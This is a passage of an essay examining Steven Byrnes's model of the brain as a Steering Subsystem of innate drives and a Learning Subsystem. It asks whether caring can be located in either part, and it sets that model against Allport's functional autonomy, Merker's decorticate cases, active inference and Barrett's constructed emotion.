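Byrnes tests the popular picture with the example of a person on hunger strike for freedom. The striker might say that the desire to eat is an animal urge, while the desire for freedom comes from reason or from their true self. Hunger might then seem to come from the Steering Subsystem, and the wish for freedom from the Learning Subsystem.

Byrnes thinks that both desires ultimately come from innate drives. He asks why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes. The striker may answer that freedom leads to something else, but then one can ask why that matters, and eventually something must simply feel good or bad. He makes the same argument with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns the rules of its games. If its reward were always zero, he writes, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice.

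On this account, the hunger striker's dilemma resembles that of someone who is both hungry and sleepy and cannot eat and sleep at once. But Byrnes accepts an important difference, which is that the striker seems to use far more foresight in pursuing freedom than in pursuing food. A striker may announce the strike in public, for example, to make it harder to give in later, but strikers rarely plan as carefully to make sure they eat. Since the same cortex makes plans for both desires, a difference in intelligence cannot explain this.

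His explanation is that people closely associate thinking about themselves with thinking about how they look to others. To commit themselves in advance, strikers have to think about themselves being tempted tomorrow. That brings to mind how others would see them, which triggers social instincts such as pride. A plan to hold out therefore feels good, while a plan to have someone smuggle in sandwiches feels shameful, though both require equal foresight. In Byrnes's model, the good feeling keeps the first plan in mind long enough for the striker to develop it.

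This explanation has an advantage over the idea that reasoning naturally leads to restraint, because it implies that people will use foresight to pursue indulgence when others admire it, and they do seem to do this. In a group that respects heavy drinking, people may plan a drunken weekend well in advance and make promises to one another so that nobody backs out.

But people also restrict their own future choices in private, over things that nobody would admire. They put the alarm clock across the room, or the biscuits on a high shelf. Byrnes could say that they imagine an audience, but if he can always say that, it is hard to think of a plan that would be evidence against his view.

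His own model also suggests a simpler explanation. If predictions of bodily events fade quickly with distance, as he suggested to explain the rats that failed to adjust, hunger would strongly influence whether to eat the bread on the table but only weakly influence plans for next week. Foresight would then favour whichever desire depends less on the present state of the body, whether or not anyone admires it. To compare the two explanations, researchers could study long-term goals that people keep secret or are slightly ashamed of. If Byrnes is right, people should be worse at binding themselves to those goals than to ones they are proud of.

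The striker's feeling that freedom is "what I really want" also needs an explanation. Byrnes thinks people learn the concepts "me" and "my urges" as they learn other concepts, not by directly observing the brain. If so, the feeling may be sincere and still not show which part of the brain a desire comes from. Hume would have called the wish for freedom a calm passion that the striker mistakes for reason.

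### Two gears in one machine

Byrnes compares the two subsystems to connected gears in a single machine and considers it a mistake to treat them as rival agents. The Learning Subsystem cannot keep a thought in mind unless the Steering Subsystem gives it a good enough valence. The Steering Subsystem does not understand the world and has no explicit goals for the future.

Byrnes gives the example of a person who decides to have surgery on their own Steering Subsystem. The cortex produces the idea, innate circuits give it a strongly positive valence, and the person goes ahead. Byrnes says that describing this as the Learning Subsystem outwitting the Steering Subsystem misses the point.

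Someone can fool a device that has no goals, for instance by holding a lit match next to a thermostat, but that person must want the room to be cold. In the surgery example, the Learning Subsystem has no separate goal to pursue against the Steering Subsystem, because the idea survived only through its positive valence. The operation might still defeat the purposes for which the innate circuits evolved, but the circuits don't represent those purposes as goals.

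Byrnes thinks Hawkins makes the two-agents mistake. The first chapter of Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains* is titled "Old Brain—New Brain". His old brain is everything except the neocortex, so it includes the hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. He thinks a crocodile's brain is roughly like ours but without a proper neocortex. This repeats MacLean's evolutionary error, because crocodiles have a well-developed pallium. Hawkins's division also groups several structures that learn with the innate drives.

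Hawkins illustrates the division with a conversation between the old brain and the neocortex. The old brain says it is hungry, and the neocortex calmly describes two routes to food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. When the old brain hears the word "tiger", it releases chemicals that stop the second plan. Byrnes likes the basic division of labour, in which one part proposes plans and another judges them. But an innate circuit cannot understand the word "tiger", and the conversation skips the step that his Thought Assessors are meant to supply.

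When people picture the brain as a conversation between a calm, intelligent speaker and a crude, excitable one, most will identify with the calm one and credit it with their best intentions. This may be why Hawkins attributes hopes for the future to the neocortex, even though by his own account it cannot have them.

Even Byrnes fell into this habit when discussing Hawkins's book. He wrote that the neocortex knows whether he is popular but does not care, while the old brain cares very much but is too stupid to know. By his later standard, neither part of the brain cares about popularity on its own. The innate circuits have no concept of popularity, and the cortex can represent it but gives it no value without those circuits.

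## Whether the split locates caring

Byrnes holds that every human motivation comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem. It is tempting to conclude that people's caring must be there too. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A learner that never receives any reward ends up with no preferences.
2. All human reward originates in the Steering Subsystem.
3. So human caring is located in the Steering Subsystem.

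Byrnes defends the first two premises but does not draw the conclusion, because he thinks neither subsystem wants anything on its own. He is right not to draw it, since it also requires the premise that a thing is located wherever it came from. That is not generally true: a loaf baked in a bakery can be in someone's kitchen. The first two premises need testing as well.

### Does a learner need reward in order to care?

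Byrnes's example of MuZero with a reward that is always zero fits the first premise. If R is 0 everywhere in the Bellman equation, a value of 0 for every situation satisfies the equation, and no situation is worth more than any other. But MuZero's programmers designed it to get all its preferences from reward, so the example only shows what happens to learners of that kind. A language model trained to imitate people can act as if it prefers some things to others before anyone rewards it.

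An animal could also be born with some preferences already in its learning circuits. Under the textbook rule, these would fade without reward, because the learned value would drop each time an expected reward failed to arrive. In the accept mode of Byrnes's model, they would not fade this way, because a learned estimate serves as its own training signal and so produces no error. An inborn bias in the striatum could therefore last until an innate circuit overrode it.

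Byrnes's second argument is the regress in the hunger striker example, which ends at something that simply feels good or bad. He says this feeling has to come from an innate drive. The regress shows that the chain of reasons ends, but it could end at something learned. When Byrnes found himself reaching for his phone without knowing why, he had no further reason to give. An innate drive may have helped produce that desire without being one of his reasons.

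The third support is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Byrnes argues that without the Steering Subsystem, the cortex could only build a world model by predicting sensory input, so it would learn what is the case but nothing about what ought to be. But Hume's point is about which statements follow from which, and a brain can acquire a desire without inferring it, as when a new smoker starts to crave cigarettes. The premise depends instead on two empirical claims: that the cortex starts out with no preferences, and that without reward it learns only to predict. The taste areas of the insula are a likely exception to the first claim.

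People who understand morality but are unmoved by it are better evidence than any of these arguments. Byrnes has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well. They could make elaborate plans, and he thinks such people can say correctly what is honourable or just if they try. He also cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which describes classes that were meant to teach psychopaths empathy but made them better at faking it.

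So learning more about other people's feelings did not make these students care about them. That supports a separation between knowing and caring but doesn't show which part of the brain was different. Byrnes guesses that innate social drives vary in strength and can be so weak as to be effectively absent. The difference could also lie in the amygdala, most of which he counts as part of the Learning Subsystem.

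### Does all reward start in the Steering Subsystem?

Curiosity is an awkward case for the second premise. A reader asked Byrnes whether it might arise from how the cortex is organized, for instance as a drive to reduce the cortex's own prediction errors. Byrnes replied that signals from the cortex certainly feed into the brainstem's calculation of reward. He wrote that if a connection from one to the other does something important, which side the circuit belongs to is "a little bit arbitrary", though in the examples he has seen it makes more sense to count it with the hypothalamus and brainstem.

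The premise is partly a matter of labelling, because the last step in computing a reward may happen in the brainstem even when most of the information comes from the cortex.

Another reader, commenting on Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), argued that much of morality comes from culture. The reader said that for most of history, people who saw slaves suffer every day had no objection to slavery, and that hardly anyone had utilitarian intuitions before the 18th century. The reader thought some people now feel these intuitions strongly because they have been exposed to the ideas for long enough. Byrnes replied that innate drives make people want to absorb culture, especially from people they regard as high-status. He added that every social movement draws on something people naturally find motivating, such as compassion, spite or indignation, and that nobody campaigns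 about whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves.

This is a good defence of the premise, but it limits what the drives can explain. If slaveholders and abolitionists had the same drives, those drives explain why people have moral concerns at all but leave open much of what those concerns are. Byrnes accepts that the drives may not determine which moral views people end up with.

### Origin, content and control

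One can ask where a care originates, where the brain holds its content, and what controls it at a given moment. These questions have different answers in Byrnes's model.

In *Perils*, Byrnes describes two learning processes that run throughout life. One changes beliefs but not desires, as when someone hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the other creates new desires, as when someone tries a new activity and enjoys it. He expects the brain to store beliefs and desires in separate but connected forms.

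A simplified formula shows how this could work. Suppose the learned estimate of valence for a thought is

v = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is the activity of one concept in the cortex, and each w is the strength of its connection to the striatum. For example, a woman thinks about walking through the rain to see an old friend. Seeing the friend has a weight of 3 and getting wet has a weight of −1. Both concepts are fully active (x = 1), so v is 3 − 1 = 2, and she gets up to go. If she then sees that the rain has stopped, the second x falls to 0 and v rises to 3. This changes what she knows without changing her weights. A quarrel with the friend would instead change the first weight.

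In this picture, learned caring and knowledge are in different places, but both are inside the Learning Subsystem. The weight of 3 is a connection strength, and it concerns her friend only because of what the cortical neurons at the other end represent.

No innate circuit represents freedom or a particular friend. People must therefore learn the concepts of most things they care about, even if every one of those cares originated in an innate drive. The table applies the three questions to Byrnes's model.

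| What she cares about | Where it originates | Where its content is held | What controls it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taste of sugar in her mouth | A taste drive | Innate taste circuits | Mostly innate circuits |
| Fetching a sweater | A drive to stay warm | Cortex | A learned estimate, until the sweater is on |
| Her friend's happiness | Social drives | Cortex | Learned estimates and innate social circuits |

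In the accept mode, the verdict on the current thought comes from the learned estimate. The Steering Subsystem still has control, since it could have overridden the verdict, but it adds nothing to it.

### What remains without a cortex

If the Steering Subsystem could care on its own, an animal with no cortex should still want things, and to some extent it does. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, points to mammals that still behave purposefully after experimenters remove their cortex. According to *Situational Understanding in the Human and the Machine*, such animals can still learn in a rudimentary way, and a casual observer may sometimes be unable to tell them from intact ones. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* adds that they still show emotional behaviour.

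The human cases are children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cerebral hemispheres. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes them as having a sleep-wake cycle, responding appropriately to some stimuli, and expressing emotions and preferences.

Merker thinks the upper brainstem combines sensations with immediate goals and feelings to guide action, and that the cortex supplies more elaborate content. If he is right, these children have a simple form of caring that does not depend on a learned model of the world.

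The evidence on the children is thin, however. Merker knew of only one published study that had assessed such children in near-optimal conditions, and it covered four children. He therefore joined an internet group for their parents and carers. By his account, quoted in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, he read more than 26,000 e-mails, saved about 1,200 that contained useful observations, and spent a week with five families at Disney World, where he recorded four hours of video. Parents know their children far better than a doctor who sees them briefly, but they also have strong motives to interpret a reflex as a sign of feeling.

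The children may also have more cortex than the name of the condition suggests. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that a scan of one such brain shows a remnant of the frontal lobe. The rats Merker relied on, by contrast, may have lost more than their cortex. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, which considers his argument an overreach, mentions a later report that the rats were really left with a midbrain.

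A commentary published with Merker's article, *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007), objects that none of this behaviour seems to require reflective consciousness. That objection matters less here, since an animal can want food without reflecting on wanting it.

A bigger difficulty is that removing the cortex does not remove all of the Learning Subsystem. The striatum and cerebellum may survive, and Merker cites research on rats in which the striatum and neighbouring structures belonged to a "general learning system" that receives sensory information by routes that bypass the cortex. Some of what a decorticate animal wants may therefore be learned.

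Adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides usually enter a vegetative state, in which they are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. Merker attributes this to the disruption of brainstem circuits that normally receive signals from the cortex. He may be right, but then we can't conclude from the loss of caring in these adults that caring was in the cortex, or from its survival in the children that an ordinary adult's brainstem could care without a cortex. The cases fit the idea that the Steering Subsystem and some older learning circuits are enough for simple wants, but they provide very little evidence about a grown woman's concern for her friend.

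### How a drive could reach a friend

For that concern to originate in an innate drive, the drive has to connect to a concept the cortex learned. Byrnes calls the question of how it does so the **symbol grounding problem**. He proposes an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and still calls it a sketch in the 2026 version.

The account starts with crude detectors in the brainstem for faces, voices, human movement and touch. Byrnes thinks they all switch on one signal in the Steering Subsystem, which he labels "thinking of a conspecific" (another member of the same species). Thought Assessors then learn which thoughts tend to accompany this signal, so a thought about an absent friend can later switch it on too.

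This learning could easily go wrong if the Thought Assessors learned from whatever a person was thinking. A man daydreaming about Taylor Swift when his brainstem detected a spider would come to feel alarm about Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem first forces the man's attention onto the spider, which clears away the daydream, and only then do the Thought Assessors learn. While a person is only imagining something, the Thought Assessors still make predictions, but their learning rate is zero or close to it.

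The cortex normally keeps its model of bodily feelings in line with signals from the person's own body. Byrnes suggests that the "conspecific" signal loosens this link for a fraction of a second, so that any feeling active in the cortex at that moment reflects the feelings of whoever the person is attending to.

His example is a tyrannical boss named Zoe. One Thought Assessor has learned that talking to Zoe is stressful, and it predicts stress whenever she approaches. A second has learned that the conscious feeling of stress goes with actual stress in the body. When Zoe looks stressed and the link to the body is loosened, the second one responds to *her* stress. The Steering Subsystem can distinguish her stress from one's own because the "conspecific" signal is on.

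Byrnes then adds a setting for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and another for how much is at stake. Simplified, the effect on valence is

stakes × friend or enemy × how the other person seems to feel

Suppose a neighbour and a boss both count as mild friends (+0.5) and both look unhappy (−2). If the stakes are 1 with the neighbour and 3 with the boss, the effects are −1 and −3. If an enemy (−1) looks equally unhappy and the stakes are 1, the effect is +2, which is spite. Byrnes later named the friendly side of this circuit "Sympathy Reward" in *Social drives 1* (2025).

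The same circuit could make people want to be liked. It responds most strongly during moments such as eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about you. So the reward often comes when somebody is pleased *with you*, and you learn to want that. Byrnes calls this **Approval Reward**. He thinks it generalizes to imagined audiences and affects most people thousands of times a day. Experience can also affect whether someone cares more about being liked or about other people's welfare. In his example, a woman named Phoebe barely reacts to people at the edge of her view but reacts reliably to eye contact, so she ends up caring more about admiration.

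Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the Thought Assessors and fairly confident about the middle steps, but he calls the circuits for particular social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best. Nobody has found the "conspecific" signal. He guesses that it is in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, where Liu and colleagues recorded their isolation neurons. Rats will free a trapped companion they feel friendly towards, but he admits a simpler rule could explain this, such as an innate reward for hearing a happy squeak. A reader of his earlier post, *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 13*, suggested that a child might come to fear strangers without any dedicated circuit, by learning that some things move in ways simple physical rules do not predict.

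Even if the whole sketch is right, the innate circuit registers only that somebody seems pleased. The knowledge of who the friend is and why they are pleased is in the cortex. Byrnes guesses that the Thought Assessors that detect other people's feelings are also in the cortex, towards the front and middle of the brain. The reward for compassion would originate in the hypothalamus but depend at every moment on things the person has learned.

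### Replacing an adult's drives

Suppose surgeons replaced the Steering Subsystem of the woman with the old friend. The new one gives no reward for company or kindness but a large reward for burying nuts, as a squirrel's does. They connect it to the same inputs and outputs and leave the rest of her brain alone.

Her reactions to everything that innate circuits judge directly would change at once. If the new circuits did not respond to sugar, her next spoonful of ice cream would give her no pleasure. Her reactions to some learned cues would change too, as the salt-deprived rats' reaction to the salt lever did. Her Thought Assessors could still detect that her friend was sad, but the new circuits would not make her feel bad in response, so her sympathy would lose its immediate force.

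On Saturday she would probably still set off to see her friend, because her learned estimate of the visit's value is high and the new circuits would use it in the accept mode. The visit would then disappoint her. With a starting value of 1, a reward of 0 from each visit and a learning rate of 0.2, her estimate would fall to about 0.51 after three visits and 0.11 after ten. If she happened to bury a nut, she would enjoy it a great deal and want to do it again.

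Depression offers a comparison. Byrnes notes in *Perils* that depressed people may find that things they used to enjoy are now unpleasant, and then stop wanting to do them. The comparison is rough because depression may alter the learned estimates directly as well as the rewards.

The psychologist Gordon Allport would have expected more of her old life to survive. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them, leaving a bond that is "historical, not functional", just as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it. He was arguing against William McDougall, who, much like Byrnes, held that only instincts can be prime movers.

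Allport's examples include a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living, became a rich banker, and still longs for the sea. Another is a workman who cannot bring himself to do a careless job, although high standards now cost him money. A third is a mother who did not want her child and at first looked after it for fear of the neighbours, but who comes to love it and stays loyal to it when it grows up to be a criminal.

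These cases show that a motive can last after its first reward is gone, but not that it can last without any reward. The banker no longer needs to go to sea to earn a living, but he may still enjoy the wind or the memory of being admired for his skill. The mother's care may have brought her into contact with her child often enough for an innate drive to take over.

One of Allport's experimental examples is closer to what the swap requires. Olson put an irritating substance on rats' ears twice, four days apart, which made them scratch. A month after the first application, their ears showed no trace of irritation under a microscope, but they still scratched far more than other rats. The original reason for scratching was gone, and no obvious new one had replaced it. Allport acknowledged that the experiment did not show whether the habit was permanent.

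McDougall had objected that if habits can become motives, the most practised habits should be the strongest motives, yet people have no overwhelming urge to get dressed. Allport conceded the point and limited his claim to skills and interests that remain incomplete. A child who is still learning to walk wants to walk, and a scientist always has more problems to solve. By that standard, a friendship might survive the operation longer than a routine would, but it is hard to see why incompleteness should keep a desire alive if pursuing it never felt good again.

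In *Heritability, behaviorism, and within-lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that rewards usually keep reshaping people throughout their lives, rather than leaving them stuck with what they learned in childhood. His reasons are that the effects of parenting on personality fade in adulthood, that whole societies change their minds about things like gay marriage, and that people can behave very differently with friends and with family. He accepts that childhood accents and some phobias do persist.

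But his evidence mostly concerns broad traits and opinions, and an attachment to one person may behave differently. A commenter also pointed out that there are far more possible ways to live than anyone can try, so early experience could still have lasting effects by determining which rewards a person ever encounters.

In Byrnes's own model, some cares can last. A fear of spiders can sustain itself through thousands of harmless encounters, as he thinks David Burns's fear of heights did. Compassion may also be partly protected from unlearning. In *Perils*, he imagines an all-powerful being who offers his spouse a small bubble tea if he agrees to the destruction of a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though he would never meet the aliens and nobody would ever know. He explains that people learn compassion when others are physically present and do not unlearn it when they are absent,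 because the learning is paused. A reader expected at least 1–5% of people to accept such offers, and Byrnes agreed that he was showing only that this kind of caring is possible. The pause might not protect compassion in the swap, since the surgeons have replaced the Steering Subsystem, which controls it.

People can also protect their desires deliberately. Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted, so an existing desire keeps him away from a reward that would give him a new one. The woman might notice after two dull visits that her affection was fading and decide to write letters instead. As long as her old estimates stayed high, they could lead her to make plans that would keep them high.

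The Steering Subsystem is a goal module in the same sense as AlphaZero's reward function during training, because replacing it eventually changes most of what the system pursues. It works like a goal slot only for things that innate circuits can evaluate directly, such as tastes and bodily needs.

Suppose the surgeons had instead given her another adult's Learning Subsystem and left her drives alone. She would immediately forget her friend and look for the donor's friend. This swap has a larger immediate effect on her particular cares than replacing her drives would, but it also replaces her knowledge. Exchanging only the striatum would not separate the two. Its weights developed together with one particular cortex, and each cortex learns its own arrangement of concepts, so a weight that was attached to a friend in the donor might be attached to something unrelated in her, such as soy sauce.

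Byrnes's case of someone who chooses surgery on their own Steering Subsystem also raises the question of where the wish for different drives comes from. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) argues that people's wishes about their own desires come mostly from Approval Reward. Roughly, people want to have the desires that would impress their friends and idols. A man might therefore choose an operation to make himself less vain partly because he is proud of being the sort of person who would. If the operation worked by weakening Approval Reward, it would also remove the main source of his wish to be less vain. The learned estimate might sustain that wish for a while, but whether he stayed glad of the operation would depend increasingly on his new circuits.

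## Theories in which the brain does not separate knowing from caring

It makes sense to ask where caring is located only if caring differs from knowing. Some neuroscientists and philosophers doubt that it does. If a desire is just a kind of prediction, or if the same networks do both the thinking and the feeling, the brain can't be divided into one part for knowing and another for caring.

### Desire as a kind of prediction

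The best-developed such theory is **active inference**, which comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. To pick up a mug, the brain predicts the sensations of already holding it, and reflexes move the arm until those sensations arrive. In the same way, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects that it will not be hungry. The philosopher Andy Clark concludes that desires are predictions too, and that a single kind of state can serve as both belief and desire.

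The theory is appealing because one principle could explain perception, movement and motivation. One objection is that an animal that only wanted its predictions to come true should sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Defenders reply that animals also persistently predict good outcomes, such as having a full stomach, even when the evidence is against them. As the animal in the dark room gets hungrier, that prediction becomes more wrong, until the animal has to leave and eat.

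Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, accept that this is an elegant account of how the spinal cord carries out motor commands, but doubt that one state can be both a belief and a desire. While someone reaches for a mug, the prediction "my hand is on the mug" is false. To explain why the brain doesn't correct it, the theory has to assume that the brain gives the prediction a lot of weight and the evidence from the senses very little. But people can watch their hand and adjust if something knocks it off course, so they seem to simultaneously represent where the hand is and where they want it to be. Yon and colleagues also point to addicts who expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it.

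The philosopher Colin Klein raises a related problem about learning, which Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum describe in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. Suppose a person drinks because they predict "when I am thirsty, I drink water." This prediction has to resist evidence, or a long period of thirst without water would weaken it. Yet it should change at once if the person learns that the water is contaminated. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but the brain would need a huge number of such exceptions. If desires are separate from beliefs, the person can simply stop wanting that water.

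### How the division returns

Since 2015, Friston and others have used a version of the theory that also covers planning. The agent scores each plan by its **expected free energy**, G, and favours plans with low scores. Put simply, G measures how unclear the agent expects its observations to be, plus how far it expects the results to be from what it prefers:

G = ambiguity + risk

risk = Σ Q(o) log [Q(o) / P\*(o)]

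Here Q(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent follows the plan, and P\*(o) is the probability that the agent's preferences assign to that outcome. Some versions also subtract a bonus for what the agent expects to learn about how the world works. The risk can be split into two sums:

risk = Σ Q(o) log Q(o) − Σ Q(o) log P\*(o)

The second sum is the average of log P\*(o) over the outcomes the agent expects. Raising that average lowers the risk, so log P\*(o) acts as a reward for outcome o. One can also express any reward r(o) this way by making P\*(o) proportional to e raised to the power r(o). Then log P\*(o) equals r(o) plus a constant that is the same for every plan.

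Suppose a man at home gives "warm" a preferred probability of 0.9 and "cold" 0.1. The table compares three plans, using natural logarithms and assuming no ambiguity.

| Plan | Chance of being warm | Average log preference | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the couch | 10% | −2.08 | 1.76 |
| Fetch a thin sweater | 80% | −0.54 | 0.04 |
| Turn up the heating | 100% | −0.11 | 0.11 |

The sweater has the lowest risk, because an 80% chance of warmth is closer to his preferred 90% than certainty is. If plans were scored on log preference alone, he would turn up the heating instead. This oddity goes away when the preference is stronger. If "warm" has a preferred probability of 0.99, the heating has a risk of 0.01 and the sweater 0.43.

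*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) reports a similar effect in simulations. Agents had to cross a nine-square grid from one corner to the opposite one, and six of the 256 possible plans worked. Agents that knew only their final destination came to rate some failing plans above working ones. They had seldom tried those failing plans, so they had only a vague idea of where the plans led, and a vague prediction counted as less risky than a confident prediction of ending up in the wrong place. Agents that strongly preferred a particular square at each step did much better, and all succeeded from the eighth attempt onward.

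A preference in active inference does not work exactly like a reward, but Torresan and colleagues conclude that choosing the preferences is effectively the same as designing a reward function, and in most such models the researcher has to choose them in advance. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) distinguishes the two because rewards are related to outcomes while preferences are part of an agent's beliefs. But "belief" here is a technical term for any probability distribution. As Junker and colleagues point out, calling a preference a belief in this sense doesn't mean that the agent revises it to fit the world.

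*pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely available program for building active inference agents. The program stores an agent's beliefs and preferences in separate arrays. Array A holds the agent's beliefs about what it will observe in each situation, B its beliefs about how actions change the situation, and D its beliefs about where it starts. Array C holds its preferences. For example, C might give a high probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees.

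Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue. It updates A and comes to expect blue, but C stays the same, so the agent still prefers red. It therefore has separate beliefs and desires in Hume's sense.

Array C also passes the swap test. If a programmer changes the preferred colour to blue, the agent can immediately use everything it has learned to pursue blue, because it scores its plans again each time. C is therefore a goal slot in the strict sense, which Byrnes's Steering Subsystem mostly is not. A theory meant to do without desires thus separates knowledge from goals more cleanly than the two-part model of the brain does. But this separation is in software for small problems, and it does not show that the brain stores preferences separately.

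The separation between knowing and caring is less clear if the agent also learns its preferences by counting what it observes, as in a 2021 proposal by Noor Sajid and colleagues. Junker and colleagues compare the result to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than any other dish, concludes that he likes it, and eats it for the rest of his life. In Sajid's simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. People can tell whether they like a dish after one bite, which Byrnes's innate taste circuits would explain.

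Supporters of active inference disagree about desire. *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) argues that the theory is compatible with ordinary talk of beliefs and desires, although its mathematics has no term for desire. *Active Inference* (2026), which applies the theory to AI systems, goes further and argues that separating belief-like from desire-like states is an advantage, because it makes an agent's behaviour easier to explain.

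Clark's version contradicts Byrnes's model because it leaves no role for a separate source of reward. The version with separate preferences mostly describes the same brain as Byrnes's model, using different mathematics. It does not specify where the preferences come from, so the hypothalamus and brainstem could supply them. Byrnes finds every discussion of active inference "pretty confused and incoherent". In his own model, the cortex also learns by reducing prediction errors, but he distinguishes this from *wanting* to reduce them. People's love of novelty is evidence against such a desire, though their dislike of being confused is consistent with it.

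An experiment with neurons in a dish could help distinguish the two theories. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues connected a culture of cortical neurons to a simplified game of Pong. The neurons received predictable stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and unpredictable stimulation when it missed, and their play improved. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, a forum post, argues that this improvement is hard to understand without active inference. The culture had no hypothalamus or brainstem, so if it really did favour predictable input, cortical neurons can have a preference that doesn't come from a Steering Subsystem.

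A simpler possibility than active inference is that random stimulation disrupts whichever connections were active before a miss and leaves alone the ones that led to hits. Researchers could test this by following each miss with a burst that is just as disruptive but always has the same pattern. If active inference is right, the burst should lose its effect as the neurons learn to predict it.

### Emotions as constructions

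In the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's **theory of constructed emotion**, the brain's main job is to predict what the body will need and prepare for it. An emotion arises when the brain uses concepts learned from experience and culture to make sense of sensations from the body and the world. A racing heart can therefore be part of fear, excitement or anger, depending on the concept the brain applies. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) quotes Barrett's view that three large networks form the core of this process. All three are mainly cortical, and in her theory no emotion has its own innate circuit.

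Barrett's usual opponent is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who argued that people everywhere share facial expressions for a few basic emotions. Both sides have tested this in remote communities. Ekman's method with the Fore people of New Guinea was roughly to tell them a story about an emotion and ask which photograph of a face matched it. They did better than chance. Barrett's group asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of faces into piles, and their piles did not match the six emotions on Ekman's list.

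In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Byrnes argues that these results do not conflict. Any better-than-chance matching shows that expressions are not pure social convention. But a listener also learns from a story about anger what the experimenter means by anger, so the test cannot show that the listener already had the concept. Free sorting tests people's concepts better, but it is a poor way to find out whether expressions are innate, because people may have some other reason for grouping the photographs.

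Byrnes himself thinks that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate reactions, such as vomiting, laughing and a certain involuntary smile, and that people learn emotion concepts in the cortex. These concepts need not match the innate reactions, just as words for body parts differ between languages although human hands are the same everywhere. English speakers rarely have a word for the bump at the base of the thumb, but one Amazonian language has a common word for it. Similarly, English speakers use the single word "fear" for freezing, fleeing and fighting, which involve different bodily states.

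Barrett accepts that some reactions, including vomiting, freezing and fainting, are innate in all humans. She is more doubtful about smiling, and cites a historian's claim that the ancient Romans did not smile when they were happy. Another classicist has disputed the claim about the Romans, and blind babies smile without anyone teaching them.

Byrnes acknowledges that the comparison with anatomy has a weakness, because a new emotion concept can change the emotion, whereas a new word for part of the hand doesn't change the hand. If people learn from their culture that grief makes them sleepy, they may become sleepy when somebody dies. Byrnes's model allows for this, because a learned prediction of crying can help trigger crying. Learned concepts therefore influence when people cry, although the innate circuit still determines what crying is.

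Barrett would probably reject this compromise. In 2025, Karlijn van Heijst and colleagues proposed a similar one, in which theories like Ekman's explain physical states of the body and Barrett's explains the feelings that arise from them. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (2025), Barrett and colleagues replied that this division seriously misrepresents their theory, because they do not think an emotion is a ready-made bodily state with a feeling added afterwards.

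The disagreement is real but mostly concerns what emotions are, not where motivation comes from. The 2025 review, which favours the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's rival theory, criticises Barrett for not basing her account on rewards and punishments. A brain that regulates the body in advance still needs a standard for what counts as a good state, such as a safe level of blood sugar. If that standard is innate, Barrett's theory includes something very like Byrnes's drives, but if the cortex constructs the standard as well, her theory conflicts with his.

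Researchers could test Byrnes's model against Barrett's theory by stimulating the same small group of hypothalamic cells in patients who have learned different emotion concepts. Byrnes's model implies that the immediate bodily reaction and the basic urge should be much the same, even if the patients describe them differently. If the reaction changed with the concept, that would favour Barrett's theory.

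### Networks instead of regions

In *On the relationship between emotion and cognition* (2008), the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argues that complex behaviour depends on shifting groups of brain areas, none of which is purely emotional or purely cognitive. The amygdala, for example, also affects attention and perception, and areas of prefrontal cortex known for reasoning also respond to rewards and threats. An area's function depends on which other areas it is interacting with at the time.

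In a 2002 experiment, Pessoa and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at fearful, happy and neutral faces. When people paid attention to the faces, the amygdala responded more to the emotional ones than to the neutral ones. When they had to concentrate on comparing the angles of two bars instead, the difference disappeared. So a response that many researchers had considered automatic depended on attention.

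This is good evidence against an emotional brain that works independently of a thinking one, but Byrnes does not believe in that division either. He puts most of the amygdala and all of the prefrontal cortex in the Learning Subsystem, so he expects them to work closely together. Brain scans are also much better at showing activity in the cortex than in the tiny cell groups of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The recordings from hungry and thirsty mice are a more direct challenge to his view, because neurons in both subsystems carried information about the current goal. Those results support Pessoa's account of how the brain holds a goal from moment to moment, but they do not show where the goal came from, since two parts that constantly exchange signals will both carry information about it.

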